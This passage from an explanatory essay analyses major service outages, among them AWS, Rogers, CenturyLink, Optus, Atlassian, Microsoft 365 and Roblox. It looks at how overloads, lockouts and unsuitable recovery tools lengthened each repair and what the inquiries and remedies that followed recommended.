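| OpenAI, 2024 | The Kubernetes API servers | Telemetry queries, then DNS lookups | Cutting queries and adding resources until engineers could remove the telemetry service |

Only the AWS outage clearly fits the definition of a metastable failure, and Huang and colleagues include it in their survey. AWS hasn't published when the original scaling activity stopped, so the classification rests on the company's description of retries and persistent congestion. Google's network was congested because it was missing capacity, and it recovered when that capacity returned, while at OpenAI the trigger was still running.

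Better retry rules would therefore have helped a great deal in the AWS outage but much less in the other two. Capacity reserved for repair traffic would have helped in all three, though Google's engineers would still have had to rebuild the lost configuration.

Without such reserved capacity, engineers have to cut other traffic, which usually makes the outage worse for some users. When AWS's engineers paused DynamoDB in 2015, it went from failing about half of its requests to serving no customers for a while, and other AWS services that relied on it deteriorated. Pausing it was still the right decision, and in hindsight they should have done so well before 5:06 am. But at 2:40 am they could not know that every attempt to add capacity would fail.

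The choice was harder in December 2021, because most customers' applications were working and the operators could not see which traffic was causing the trouble. Huang and colleagues advise drastic action before an overload becomes self-sustaining, but they also note that engineers who don't understand the feedback loop can hardly tell how much load to cut. Their advice is difficult to follow without monitoring data. Ideally, engineers would know the danger point in advance. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes models and simulations for predicting when a service is vulnerable.

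Where engineers can reduce the load also matters. GitHub, a service where programmers store and review code, had an outage of almost eight hours on August 18, 2026. Surfing Complexity's *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (2026) examines the company's account. A new peak in traffic overloaded GitHub's load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, and sign-ins began to fail. A bug in the code editor VS Code then turned each failure into many new requests. Traffic to the service that issues sign-in tokens for Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, rose from at most 9,000 requests per second to as many as 100,000.

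GitHub could not repair everyone's copy of the editor during the outage, so its engineers blocked the token requests at the load balancers, before they reached the overloaded service, and then gradually let them back in. They also changed the retry rules in GitHub's own gateway through a pull request, the usual way to propose and review a code change. The blogger Lorin Hochstein wondered whether the outage had made the pull request harder, but GitHub's account doesn't cover it.

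Hochstein argues that companies put too much effort into preventing the last outage and too little into handling new ones. The overloads described here mostly support this. AWS had tested its back-off behavior well, but it still failed under conditions nobody had seen. Blocking one kind of request helped in the 2015 DynamoDB outage and in the OpenAI and GitHub outages, even though the three had quite different causes.

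### When recovery causes the next overload

A repair can release a surge of delayed work. On February 3, 2026, traffic at Microsoft's cloud business spiked after an earlier outage ended. According to Azure (2026), the spike overwhelmed the service that gives programs managed identities, which they use to sign in to other services. For almost six hours, customers in two US regions had trouble creating, changing or deleting resources.

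On October 20, 2025, overload delayed EC2's recovery in AWS's Northern Virginia region. At 2:25 am, engineers finished repairing a DNS fault that had made DynamoDB unreachable. EC2's server manager can start new virtual servers only on physical machines for which it holds a current "lease", a record it must keep renewing, and many leases had expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. The manager had so many leases to restore that its attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* calls this "congestive collapse".

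This time the engineers could reach the overloaded system, but they had no established procedure for the situation. After trying several measures, they began limiting new work and restarting some of the manager's machines at 4:14 am, which emptied the queues. The manager had restored every lease by 5:28 am. By then another system had built up a backlog of network settings for new servers, which it did not clear until 10:36 am. EC2 fully recovered at 1:50 pm, more than 11 hours after the DNS repair.

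## What did official inquiries find when telephone networks locked out their operators?

Most of the evidence about the outages at Facebook, AWS, Google and OpenAI comes from the companies themselves, which decide how much to explain. Telephone companies have less choice, because regulators and parliaments investigate and demand answers when a network failure stops people from calling an ambulance. They did so after outages at CenturyLink in the United States in 2018, Rogers in Canada in 2022 and Optus in Australia in 2023.

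Outside investigators still depend on what the company tells them. The most detailed account of the Rogers outage is *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which the consulting firm Xona Partners wrote for Canada's telecommunications regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC). Xona worked mainly from Rogers's answers to its questions, and the published version leaves out many passages, including much of the repair timeline. Vaxination Informatique requested disclosure of the parts Rogers had redacted in August 2024, according to *General Information*, the CRTC's list of documents in the case.

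### Rogers, July 8, 2022

Rogers carried its mobile, home internet and business traffic over a single core network. Distribution routers linked the core routers to the equipment that served customers. The distribution routers held a full list of internet routes, and a filter kept them from sending the whole list to the core routers.

At 4:43 am Eastern time, during the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade, Rogers staff deleted the filter while tidying the routers' configuration. Core equipment began to fail within two minutes, and by 4:58 am the flood of routes had exceeded the memory of every core router. More than 12 million customers lost service, which Rogers restored gradually over the next 26 hours.

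The core routers had no limit on the number of routes they would accept, and Rogers had skipped the checks that might have caught the mistake. Rogers first rated the upgrade as high risk, but its scoring method lowered the rating as earlier phases succeeded. The sixth phase counted as low risk, so nobody had to test it in a laboratory or get senior approval. Xona called this an oversight, because changing routing filters is dangerous however well the previous steps have gone.

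Rogers engineers inspected and configured the routers through a management network, which ran over the same core. When the core failed, those working remotely could not get into the management network. The operations center, where staff monitor the network, had no backup connection from another carrier. Rogers had to send people to the routers.

Many staff had also lost phone and internet access because they used Rogers for both. The company therefore had trouble calling in the people its emergency plan required. The incident manager started a conference call 47 minutes after the deletion, and staff reached the operations center after two hours and seven minutes. Rogers took close to five hours to send competitors' SIM cards (the chips that connect phones to a carrier) to its remote sites.

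Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause. It restored service to the first large group of customers roughly two hours later, at 8:32 pm. Unlike at OpenAI, the search took up more than half of the outage.

According to Xona Partners, engineers could not read the failed routers' error logs at first. Rogers had also made several changes that night, and the response team suspected two of them. Technicians concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, instead of considering the distribution routers that were flooding them. Xona doesn't estimate how much each problem added to the delay. The lack of access to the logs probably mattered more, since the logs could have helped engineers work out which of the two changes was responsible.

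The outage also blocked many emergency calls. Rogers's antennas were still working, so many phones stayed connected to them and did not switch to a competitor's network to call 911. Rogers took three hours and 56 minutes to warn the companies that route 911 calls. It said its operations center had been cut off, but Xona replied that the warning did not have to come from there.

The timeline supports Xona. At 6:00 am, Rogers's chief technology officer told the technology chiefs of Bell and Telus, two of the companies that route 911 calls, about the outage. Rogers did not ask the 911 companies to alert emergency call centers until 8:39 am. The lockout made communication harder, but it doesn't fully explain this delay.

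### CenturyLink, December 27, 2018

The outage affected one of CenturyLink's six separate long-distance fiber networks. The Register's *How four rotten packets broke CenturyLink's network for 37 hours* (2019) quotes at length from the investigation by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator. A switching module in Denver generated four malformed data packets, and neither CenturyLink nor its supplier, Infinera, could discover why.

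Each packet was addressed to every connected device and had no expiration time. Any node (a piece of switching equipment on the fiber network) that received a packet sent copies to all its neighbors, including the one that had sent it. If every node had three neighbors, one packet would become 27 after three rounds of copying.

The packets traveled over a channel for management messages between nodes. According to BTW Media's analysis of the FCC's report, Infinera supplied its equipment with this channel switched on. CenturyLink knew about the channel but had never used it. A filter rejected packets of 64 bytes or less, but these packets were larger.

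Copying the packets used up the nodes' processing power. According to the FCC text reproduced in *Summary of CenturyLink's December 27, 2018 outage* (2019), parts of each node then fell out of sync with one another, and the nodes could no longer route customers' data. Many also became too busy to respond to administrators.

CenturyLink (2018) described the search for the cause in a letter to customers. The trouble began at 3:40 am Eastern time, and engineers first suspected a fault at a single site in New Orleans. They later isolated a device in San Antonio, which relieved some symptoms. The company sent staff to Kansas City, New Orleans, Atlanta and Chicago because engineers could not troubleshoot many affected sites remotely. The faulty card in Denver had not raised an alarm, and engineers found it only by examining logs and captured packets.

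Engineers removed the card at 9:02 pm, more than 17 hours after the trouble began. This helped little because the packets already in the network kept multiplying. Engineers had to filter the packets and close the management channel between nodes. At some nodes, someone had to log in on site.

CenturyLink did not regain its view of the network until 11:30 am on December 28, and it restored the last nodes at 11:36 pm that day, about 44 hours after the outage began. The FCC put the outage at almost 37 hours, which matches when most services had returned according to CenturyLink's letter.

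CenturyLink estimated that the outage had blocked or degraded 12.1 million calls. It told customers that 911 calls had gone through wherever it was the 911 provider, although some had arrived without the caller's location. But in Washington State, more than 13,000 calls to 911 failed. The state was moving its 911 service from CenturyLink to Comtech, and both companies were handling calls at the time.

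According to the appeals court opinion *CenturyLink Comm. LLC v. WA Utilities & Transportation Commission* (Coburn, 2025), CenturyLink still served 15 call centers directly. It set up their calls over circuits on two networks, and few if any of those calls failed. Comtech served 47 centers through four circuits, all on the network that failed. Comtech had originally divided the circuits between two suppliers, but one withdrew, and CenturyLink provided the replacements.

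The Washington Utilities and Transportation Commission fined CenturyLink $1,315,000. In *State regulators fine CenturyLink more than $1.3 million for 911 outage*, the commission blamed a preventable technical error and the network's design. CenturyLink appealed, arguing that it hadn't known Comtech's new circuits all used the same network. But an expert witness had testified that both companies should have been checking for this, and the court upheld the fine in August 2025.

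### Optus, November 8, 2023

At 4:05 am, Optus received a large set of routing changes from an international network after a routine software upgrade. According to Optus's first explanation, reported in iTnews' *Optus attributes outage to bad router data from peer*, the changes spread through its network and exceeded preset safety levels on important routers. Those routers (90, according to SBS) then disconnected from the core.

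Optus later told the Australian Senate that the routers' default settings had caused the outage, iTnews reported in *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*. According to Gizmodo Australia, the company said each router had hit a fail-safe and shut down independently.

Xona concluded that a limit on incoming routes could have prevented the Rogers outage, but Optus's routers had safety limits and disconnected when the changes exceeded them. How a router responds at its limit therefore matters as much as having one. Disconnecting may protect a single router, but Optus's routers all followed the same rule at once, as Facebook's DNS servers had in 2021.

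Engineers can't use the core to reach a router that has disconnected from it. Optus admitted that restoration had taken longer than expected. The first engineer was in the operations center by 4:45 am, and the network was largely working again by 4 pm. Only then did the engineers turn to finding the root cause, according to Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*. They could probably restore service first because the burst of routing changes had passed, whereas at Rogers the distribution routers would have kept flooding the core until someone corrected their configuration.

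Optus had not planned for a failure of this size. iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8* reported that the company had rehearsed an outage across Western Australia, but never one across the whole country. Reuters' *Australian telco Optus tells lawmakers it had no plan* (2023) adds that, because its network had alternate connections, Optus had not expected a nationwide shutdown. Those connections offered little protection when so many routers disconnected at once.

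The Optus outage affected about 10 million customers and 400,000 businesses, some for as long as 12 hours. Around 2,700 calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, failed to get through, up from an original count of 228, according to *Senate report into Optus outage recommends greater accountability* (Davis, 2024).

### What the inquiries recommended

To address the risk of lockouts, Xona recommended that all telephone companies separate the management network from the customers' network both physically, with its own equipment and lines, and logically, through its configuration. It also recommended that operations centers have a secure backup connection from another carrier and that critical staff have another means of communication, such as competitors' SIM cards. These recommendations did not bind other carriers.

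Rogers built a separate management network with its own core. It also added lines from other carriers so engineers could reach equipment at some sites without using Rogers's network, and gave competitors' SIM cards to everyone on its incident and crisis teams. In July 2024 the regulator wrote to Rogers that its measures had addressed the cause of the outage and that the company had confirmed implementing all of them (CRTC, *Telecom*, 2024).

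Rogers also announced a more expensive change, a $261 million project to give its mobile and fixed services separate cores. In 2022, separate cores would probably have kept one of the two services running, so more staff could have communicated. But engineers would still have needed a separate way into the core that failed. Xona called backup access to the management network mandatory but treated the split as a business choice. It also found that most of the $11 billion Rogers had promised to spend on its network over three years had little to do with the outage.

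In September 2022, 12 Canadian telephone companies agreed to help one another during major outages, including by carrying one another's 911 calls. Xona welcomed the agreement but noted that it was not binding. Xona also wanted companies to test what happens when antennas work but the core network does not, the situation that trapped callers on Rogers's network in 2022.

The FCC made more modest recommendations, advising companies to turn off unused features, set alarms for overloaded processors and memory, and prepare procedures for when engineers can't reach their equipment. Such procedures can save time, but they don't give engineers another way to reach the equipment. CenturyLink's outage also supports Xona's insistence on physical separation. Its management channel was meant for messages between nodes, not for customers' data, but it used the same nodes, so a flood of messages on the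 channel stopped both kinds of traffic.

CenturyLink disabled the channel throughout the affected network and added filters and better monitoring. According to BTW Media, Infinera disabled the channel on new equipment for CenturyLink and changed its manual to recommend turning it off when not in use.

The Australian government appointed Richard Bean, a former deputy chair of the communications regulator, to review the Optus outage. He made 18 recommendations in March 2024. ABC News' *Telcos to be forced to share real-time outage information* (2024) highlighted two that concern public safety more than engineers' access: telephone companies should share live information about their networks during outages, and a new body should take charge of the Triple Zero system. The government accepted all 18 and planned to carry them out within 12 to 18 months, according to the Australian Department of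 Infrastructure's *Government outlines its response to the Bean Review of Optus outage*.

Optus reconfigured its routers to stop large routing changes from spreading, and said it would consider simulating larger outages. But in September 2025 it had another Triple Zero outage. In November, Davis (2025) reported in *Optus update* that the Senate had begun an inquiry into it. An independent review led by Kerry Schott found problems in the company's workplace culture that had affected its decisions and response times. According to The Daily Aus' *Optus to adopt all recommendations from independent review*, the company agreed to adopt all of Schott's recommendations, including stronger controls to make sure staff follow the correct processes.

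## Why can working recovery tools be unfit for a very large failure?

Engineers at Facebook, OpenAI and Rogers could not reach the tools they needed. But engineers can also have access to a working recovery tool and find it of little use because its designers planned for a smaller or more recent failure.

When a recovery tool works but doesn't fit the failure, engineers have to build something new while customers wait, as Atlassian's engineers did in April 2022 and Microsoft's did in November 2026. If the tool is down instead, the repair may go quickly once engineers find another way in.

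### How Atlassian deleted 883 sites

Atlassian sells software for organizing work, including Jira for tracking tasks and Confluence for writing shared documents as a team. A customer's "site" consists of all its products, settings and user accounts.

In 2022 Atlassian wanted to remove an old add-on from its customers' sites because it had built the same functions into one of its main products. According to its post-incident review (Atlassian, 2022), one team asked another to run the deletion but supplied the identifiers of entire sites instead of the add-on's. The deletion interface accepted both kinds and gave no warning. Atlassian's chief technology officer said the script could either mark data for deletion, which left it recoverable, or delete it permanently, and that staff ran it in the wrong mode as well as with the wrong identifiers (quoted in TechRadar, 2022).

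Several checks missed the mistake. The reviewers checked how the script called the interface but not the list of identifiers. A trial in a test environment could not have caught the mistake, because the identifiers did not exist there. Atlassian then ran the script on 30 real sites, which went well because staff had collected the identifiers for those sites before the mix-up.

The next run began at 7:38 am UTC on April 5. It deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes and cut off 775 customers. Atlassian's monitoring did not detect the deletions because they went through a standard process. If the script worked at a steady pace, it had deleted about 300 sites by 7:46 am, when a customer filed the first support ticket. Atlassian declared a major incident at 8:17 am, 16 minutes after the script finished.

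The engineers knew the cause by 8:53 am but did not restore the last sites until April 18, 13 days later. They had their own tools throughout, and even tracked the restoration in Jira.

### What Atlassian's backups could restore

Atlassian's backups were intact. The company kept them for 30 days and could restore a database to any moment in that period. It restored most customers' data to its state five minutes before the deletion.

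Companies usually set two targets for recovering from a disaster. The recovery point objective limits how much recent data they may lose, and the recovery time objective limits how long the recovery may take. Atlassian met its one-hour recovery point objective but missed its recovery time objective.

Atlassian had prepared for both smaller and larger failures than this one. If a data center failed, it could switch to a standby copy, typically within two minutes. It regularly restored sites that customers had deleted by accident, for one or a few customers at a time. It could also restore all its customers to a new environment. But it had no automated way to put several hundred customers back into a system that everyone else was still using.

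This was hard because each database held the data of many customers. Rolling back a whole database would have erased the latest work of the other customers in it, and more than 99.6% of Atlassian's customers were still working normally. So engineers had to extract the deleted customers' data from the backups piece by piece. Each site also had data in many separate services, such as those for user accounts, permissions, attachments and third-party apps.

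Atlassian had an established method for restoring a few sites. Engineers created a new site and loaded the old data into it. The new site had new identifiers, so they had to find and replace the old ones in records throughout Atlassian's systems. They also had to coordinate with the makers of each site's third-party apps. This work is minor for one site but grows with every site added.

On April 9 the engineers proposed a second method, which re-created the deleted records under their old identifiers. This method removed more than half of the steps and let many of the others run at the same time.

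| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | New | Original |
| Steps | About 70, mostly in sequence | More than 30, mostly in parallel |
| Time needed | About 48 hours per batch of sites | About 12 hours per site |
| Sites restored | 112 | 771 |
| Share of affected users | 53% | About 47% |
| Period of use | April 5 to 14 | April 14 to 17 |

### The arithmetic of restoring many sites

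The total time depends on how many sites engineers can restore at once:

total time = time to prepare the method + (number of sites × hours per site) ÷ sites restored at once

A team that restores one site at a time, at 12 hours per site, can restore five sites in two and a half days. Restoring 883 sites would take 10,596 hours, or more than 14 months, and at 48 hours per site it would take almost five years. Atlassian therefore had to work on many sites in parallel from the beginning.

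Atlassian didn't publish the size of its batches, but its figures allow an estimate. Restoring 771 sites at 12 hours each takes 9,252 hours in total. The engineers did this in at most four days, or 96 hours, so they must have been restoring about 96 sites at once on average. The same calculation for the first method, spread over ten days, gives about 22 sites at once.

The second method therefore restored about 193 sites a day, roughly 17 times as many as the first method's 11. It was faster because it took a quarter of the time per site and handled slightly more than four times as many sites at once.

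These figures overstate the second method's advantage. The 112 sites restored with the first method contained more than half of the affected users, so on average they had almost eight times as many users as the others, and Atlassian noted that large databases and large groups of users could take longer. Engineers also spent part of the first ten days writing automation. Measured by users restored, the second method was only a little more than twice as fast.

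Changing methods during the outage was risky. The engineers had to modify scripts they had just written, repeat tests and run both methods side by side. Five days passed between the proposal and the switch. But Atlassian estimated that the first method would have taken three weeks to restore every affected customer. If those weeks are counted from April 5, the change saved about eight days, so it was probably the right decision.

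If the second method had been ready beforehand, restoring all 883 sites, 96 at a time, would have taken about 110 hours, or less than five days. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that large sites take no longer than small ones and that enough people are available to check them. Still, it suggests that the lack of a suitable method accounted for more of the 13 days than the restoring itself.

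Once the engineers could restore data faster, sites had to wait to be tested by hand, and Atlassian organized more than 450 support engineers in shifts to test them. Manual work also led to mistakes. For 57 customers restored early on, staff had retrieved some backups by hand, and some of the databases came from a point more than five minutes before the deletion. Atlassian found this in a later audit and recovered the missing data.

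The script had deleted about 38 sites a minute. That was almost 300 times as fast as the second method, Atlassian's fastest, which restored about eight an hour.

### Customers who could not report that their sites were gone

Atlassian's support form required customers to sign in and enter their site's web address. This normally kept out impostors and helped staff sort requests. But the script had deleted the addresses along with the sites, so the form rejected most of the people who needed it.

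Atlassian had trouble reaching these customers because the script had also deleted the site administrators' contact details. The company still had billing and technical contacts, but many were out of date. Staff took days to rebuild the list from billing systems, old support tickets, other backups and direct inquiries. When a customer got a ticket through, it often failed to appear in the right queue, because Atlassian's support software used the deleted identifiers to rank and route requests. Fixing that software took several more days.

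This part of the outage resembles the lockouts at Facebook and OpenAI more than the restoration does, because Atlassian had kept information it needed for the response inside the deleted sites. It probably prolonged the outage less than the missing restoration method did, since Atlassian knew from the start which sites it had deleted. But customers had to confirm that their restored sites worked, so the company could not finish without reaching them.

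Customers also had no reliable estimate of when their sites would return. On April 12, a week into the outage, Atlassian told the public that full restoration might take up to two weeks. It is hard to predict when a repair will finish while engineers are still working out how to do it, but Atlassian accepted that it should have admitted this uncertainty sooner.

### A defect more than three months old at Microsoft

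Microsoft 365 is Microsoft's subscription service for email, documents and online meetings. Most of the problems on November 12 and 13, 2026, were in Exchange Online, the email service, which customers reach through gateway servers.

In July, Microsoft had installed an update made specifically for these servers. According to the company's preliminary report, described in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), the update contained a defect that caused lock contention. A software lock lets only one task at a time change shared data while other tasks wait. Under heavy load, so many tasks competed for the lock that the server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines, whose processors have more cores and can run more tasks at once. Microsoft's load tests had concentrated on machines with fewer cores, so they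 did not reveal the problem.

The servers ran normally for more than three months before three conditions coincided. About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams moved automatically to the gateway that Exchange Online used. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, and on November 12 American traffic reached its daily peak. Microsoft wrote in its final report that the servers could normally have handled this combination.

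Microsoft attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated problem from the day before in its preliminary report, but to planned maintenance in its final report. The final explanation is more likely to be right, and it makes the outage look slightly more avoidable, because a company can choose when to do maintenance. Either way, the servers would not have frozen without the defect.

When a server froze, the system sent its traffic to healthy ones. This is the right response to a broken machine, but here it made the remaining servers more likely to freeze. If traffic is spread evenly, losing 14% of the servers gives each of the others about 16% more work, and losing 80% gives them five times their normal work. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

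Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) highlighted two further weaknesses in the preliminary report. Barriers meant to keep the failure within one region did not work, and Microsoft had not yet explained why. Exchange Online also had no other gateway to move to. Microsoft said this was "for scale reasons", although Teams had just moved from the same gateway to another. That move worked for Teams but added to the load on Exchange Online.

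### Why restarting and rolling back did not work

Microsoft said during the outage that its actions so far had not brought the relief it expected (statement reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *Microsoft Outage*). The company said it was now isolating some of the equipment, restarting it and letting traffic back in to see whether it remained stable.

An ordinary restart was not enough because each server that came back received a rush of waiting requests and froze again. Microsoft admitted that it had not designed its automated recovery for such a broad failure. Automated recovery like this can safely restart a few servers while many healthy ones carry the load, but at the worst point fewer than one in five servers were carrying it.

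The backlog probably mattered more than the original peak in traffic. Engineers began installing the eventual fix at 7:20 am UTC on November 13, which was 2:20 am in New York. American traffic must have been far below its peak by then, yet the servers had still not recovered by themselves. This resembles the self-sustaining overloads at AWS, except that every server also still had the defect, which a rise in load could trigger again.

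Removing the defect was the other half of the problem. Microsoft has three usual ways of undoing a change:

- a rollback, which returns software to an earlier version;
- flighting, which releases a change to small groups first so that engineers can stop it early;
- feature flags, which are switches that turn a piece of code on or off.

According to Constantin, the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna wrote that these tools were "unable to quickly revert the change" because the defect was several months old. His explanation is brief, but a defect's age can limit each tool. Flighting can't stop a release that finished in July. Going back to an old version of the software can create new faults, because that version may lack later changes that the system now needs. A flag helps only if somebody put one around the right piece of code and left it there.

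The engineers therefore wrote a new update that returned the faulty part of Windows to its previous behavior. They installed it in batches, beginning with Asia Pacific and then Europe, and restored traffic gradually. Email through a web browser was working normally worldwide by 2:17 pm UTC.

Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, gives the official length as 23 hours and 50 minutes, counted from 4:20 pm UTC on November 12. The engineers began installing the fix after 15 hours and spent the remaining eight hours and 50 minutes spreading it and bringing the servers back. An easy way to undo the July update could have saved much of the first 15 hours, though the engineers would still have needed time to find the cause. It would have saved less time after that, because they would still have had to protect each group of servers from the backlog. According to 365Fanatic's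 *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, Microsoft did not declare the incident resolved until 4:15 am UTC on November 14, after clearing the delayed email.

Tsai also quotes a commentator, Goodwins, who told Al Jazeera that many experienced engineers had left Microsoft, taking their knowledge of its systems with them. Such a loss would matter most with an old change, because the people who made it may no longer be there to explain it. But Goodwins offered no evidence that their departure had slowed the repair, and the defect, the backlog and the unsuitable tools are enough to explain a long outage.

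### The size and age of a failure

Atlassian had backups and Microsoft could roll back changes, but these recovery methods work only for failures up to a certain size and age. It would be more useful for a company to state how many customers it can restore from backups per day, whether it can do so while others keep working, and how old the damage can be. For rollbacks, it could state how many servers can fail before the restart procedure stops working, and the age of the oldest change that engineers can still reverse.

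Atlassian's backups also went back only 30 days. If a fault had quietly damaged its data for more than three months, as long as Microsoft's defect went unnoticed, the last undamaged backup would have expired. Microsoft ran into a similar time limit with delayed email. It had given incoming messages extra time to arrive, but some messages to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days still expired and bounced, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), which quotes Neowin on the final report. Office Watch, writing after the preliminary report, had said that no email was lost. Microsoft found no business email that was permanently lost.

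A company can't build a recovery tool for every failure, and Atlassian had reasonably concentrated on the kinds it had already seen. But it could have foreseen a deletion of hundreds of sites, because it had a script that could delete that many in minutes. One sensible rule would be that no single command can destroy more than the company can restore in an acceptable time. If the script had paused after every 30 sites for someone to check them, Atlassian would have had to restore only about 30, not far above the 22 or so that its first method handled at a time.

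Atlassian's remedies aimed both to limit the size of a failure and to make recovery work at a larger scale. It immediately blocked bulk deletions of sites and promised that every deletion would first be a "soft delete", which hides data but keeps it recoverable for a set period. It also promised to automate the restoration of many sites, practice it regularly, keep customers' contact details outside their sites, and let people contact support without a valid site address. In a follow-up that November, Atlassian (2022) reported that it had reduced the number of services that could delete data and was preparing a control to delay the deletion of whole sites.

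Limits on the size of a change would have done little for Microsoft, because nobody was changing the faulty code when it failed. Working barriers between regions would have helped more. They could have kept most of the servers running while engineers wrote the fix, and those servers would then have shared the load with the restarted ones.

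## What happens when status pages, alerts, chat and runbooks run on the failed service?

Atlassian's customers struggled to report their missing sites because the support form asked for the addresses of those sites. Other companies have lost other means of sharing information during outages. Customers check status pages to see which services are down, while engineers rely on dashboards, alerts, chat and runbooks, which are written instructions for operating or repairing a system. Losing a status page mostly leaves customers uninformed during the repair, but losing monitoring data or alerts can delay the repair itself.

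### Status pages that staff could not update

On February 28, 2017, a mistyped command disabled Amazon's Simple Storage Service (S3) in Northern Virginia. S3 stores files for other companies' websites and programs. About 148,000 websites relied on it, according to the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Lights out at Amazon*.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* explains that staff were investigating why the S3 billing system was running slowly. At 9:37 am Pacific time, an engineer following an established runbook ran a command to remove a few servers that the billing process used. The engineer entered one value incorrectly, and the command removed more servers than intended.

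The extra servers supported two other parts of S3. The index subsystem records where every stored object is, so S3 needs it to read, list, store or delete anything. The placement subsystem finds space for new objects and can't work without the index subsystem. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart.

AWS's engineers routinely remove and replace S3 servers without customers noticing, but they had not completely restarted either subsystem in the larger regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously in that time, and the restart and its safety checks took longer than they expected. The index began handling some requests at 12:26 pm and recovered fully at 1:18 pm. The placement subsystem recovered at 1:54 pm, four hours and 17 minutes after the command.

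AWS staff updated the company's public status page through an administrative console that depended on S3. Until 11:37 am they could not change the status of individual services, so they posted news on Twitter and in a banner on the page. S3 was still not serving any requests then, so they had presumably found a way around the dependency.

This left customers poorly informed for two hours, but nothing suggests that it delayed the repair. AWS attributes the length of the outage to the restart, which did not involve the status page. Afterward, AWS changed the console to run in several regions. It also slowed its removal tool and prevented it from taking any subsystem below its minimum capacity. AWS had planned to divide the index into smaller parts later in the year so that engineers could test recovery more thoroughly, and it moved that work up to start immediately.

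Customers who looked for information elsewhere may have had trouble too. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies listed dozens of affected companies and services, including the chat services Slack and HipChat, the alerting company PagerDuty, the monitoring company New Relic, and StatusPage, which hosts status pages for other companies. The list also included isitdownrightnow.com, a site for checking whether other sites are down. It does not show how badly each one was affected.

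Google had a similar problem on June 12, 2025. A program called Service Control checks whether each request to Google Cloud has permission and stays within the customer's quota. Two weeks earlier, Google had added code to it that crashed when it read a blank field, but the code had not yet run. At about 10:45 am Pacific time, someone entered a policy change with blank fields. Google's systems copied it worldwide within seconds, and Service Control began crashing in every region.

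According to Google's full account, which a customer reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. They had built an emergency switch for the new code and used it to turn the code off everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In a large region in the central United States, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded a database, and full recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), based on measurements from outside Google, also found that the problem was mostly over by 1:40 pm.

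Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also taken down the status system. By then the switch had been off for about 20 minutes. The engineers evidently didn't need the status system for the repair, so its loss affected only customers.

Some of those customers had traced the problem to Google Cloud before Google's status page showed an outage. Ventrata, whose online checkout had stopped working properly, told its customers at 11:27 am that it was investigating a problem at Google Cloud. Google's status page first acknowledged the outage at 11:49 am, according to a timeline by GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. Kyrala (2025), in *Incident Review*, complained that the page had stayed green for a long time despite widespread problems.

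A status page that wrongly shows everything working can do more harm than one that is down, because customers who trust it will look for the fault in their own systems and may change or restart things that were fine. If the page is down, they have a reason to suspect the provider. Google also acknowledged that some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud, so they lost their own evidence of the outage as well as Google's notice. It promised to keep its communication and monitoring systems running when the rest of Google Cloud is down.

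### Dashboards and monitoring data

Losing monitoring data slowed AWS's operators in December 2021, and it probably delayed engineers at Roblox longer two months earlier. Roblox, an online gaming platform with 50 million daily players, was down for 73 hours from October 28 to 31, 2021.

Roblox's programs found one another through Consul, a directory service made by HashiCorp. The systems that started programs and stored passwords also depended on Consul, and all of Roblox's main services relied on a single Consul cluster. When Consul slowed down, programs could no longer find each other, and the platform failed.

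The monitoring systems depended on Consul too. Roblox (2022) wrote that this loop deprived engineers of data that would have made the fault easier to find. They could still see that Consul was slow, because operations that usually took less than 300 milliseconds were taking two seconds. But they couldn't see why, and they tried several explanations in turn:

- They suspected a failing machine and replaced it.
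- They suspected too much traffic and moved Consul to machines with twice as many processor cores.
- They shut Consul down and restored it from a copy saved a few hours earlier. It worked until they let traffic from Roblox's own programs back in.
- They spent most of October 29 reducing how much those programs used Consul. It recovered again, but was failing by 2:00 am the next day.

Engineers from Roblox and HashiCorp then examined Consul itself, using detailed logs and operating-system measurements. They found many tasks waiting for one another. The cause was a streaming feature meant to reduce Consul's workload, which Roblox had extended to its traffic-routing service the day before the outage. Under very heavy reading and writing, the feature made too many tasks compete for the same channel. The more powerful machines had probably made this worse. The engineers turned the feature off,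 and Consul was back to its normal speed by 3:51 pm on October 30, about 50 hours after the first sign of trouble.

Some of Consul's machines were still slow because of an unrelated fault in BoltDB, the software library that Consul used to store its log. Each time Consul added 16 kilobytes or less to the log, BoltDB also wrote out a 7.8-megabyte list of free space. During the outage, the engineers kept the slow machines from becoming the cluster's leader. They discovered the BoltDB fault only afterward.

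Working monitoring could have saved at most the 50 hours spent on diagnosis, and probably much less. Roblox blamed most of the delay on the difficulty of diagnosing two separate faults deep inside Consul. HashiCorp had tested streaming at a similar scale without seeing the problem. But once the engineers began examining Consul's internals, they needed only about 14 hours to find and remove the first fault. They had already spent 36 hours working on machines and traffic, and better data could have led them to Consul's internals sooner.

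Roblox needed another 25 hours to bring the platform back. Its tool for installing caches could adjust a running system but was not designed to start a large one from nothing. Engineers worked through the night to get the caches running. They then let players in about 10% at a time, using DNS to send everyone else to a maintenance page. Roblox has since removed its monitoring systems' dependence on Consul and redesigned how it installs caches.

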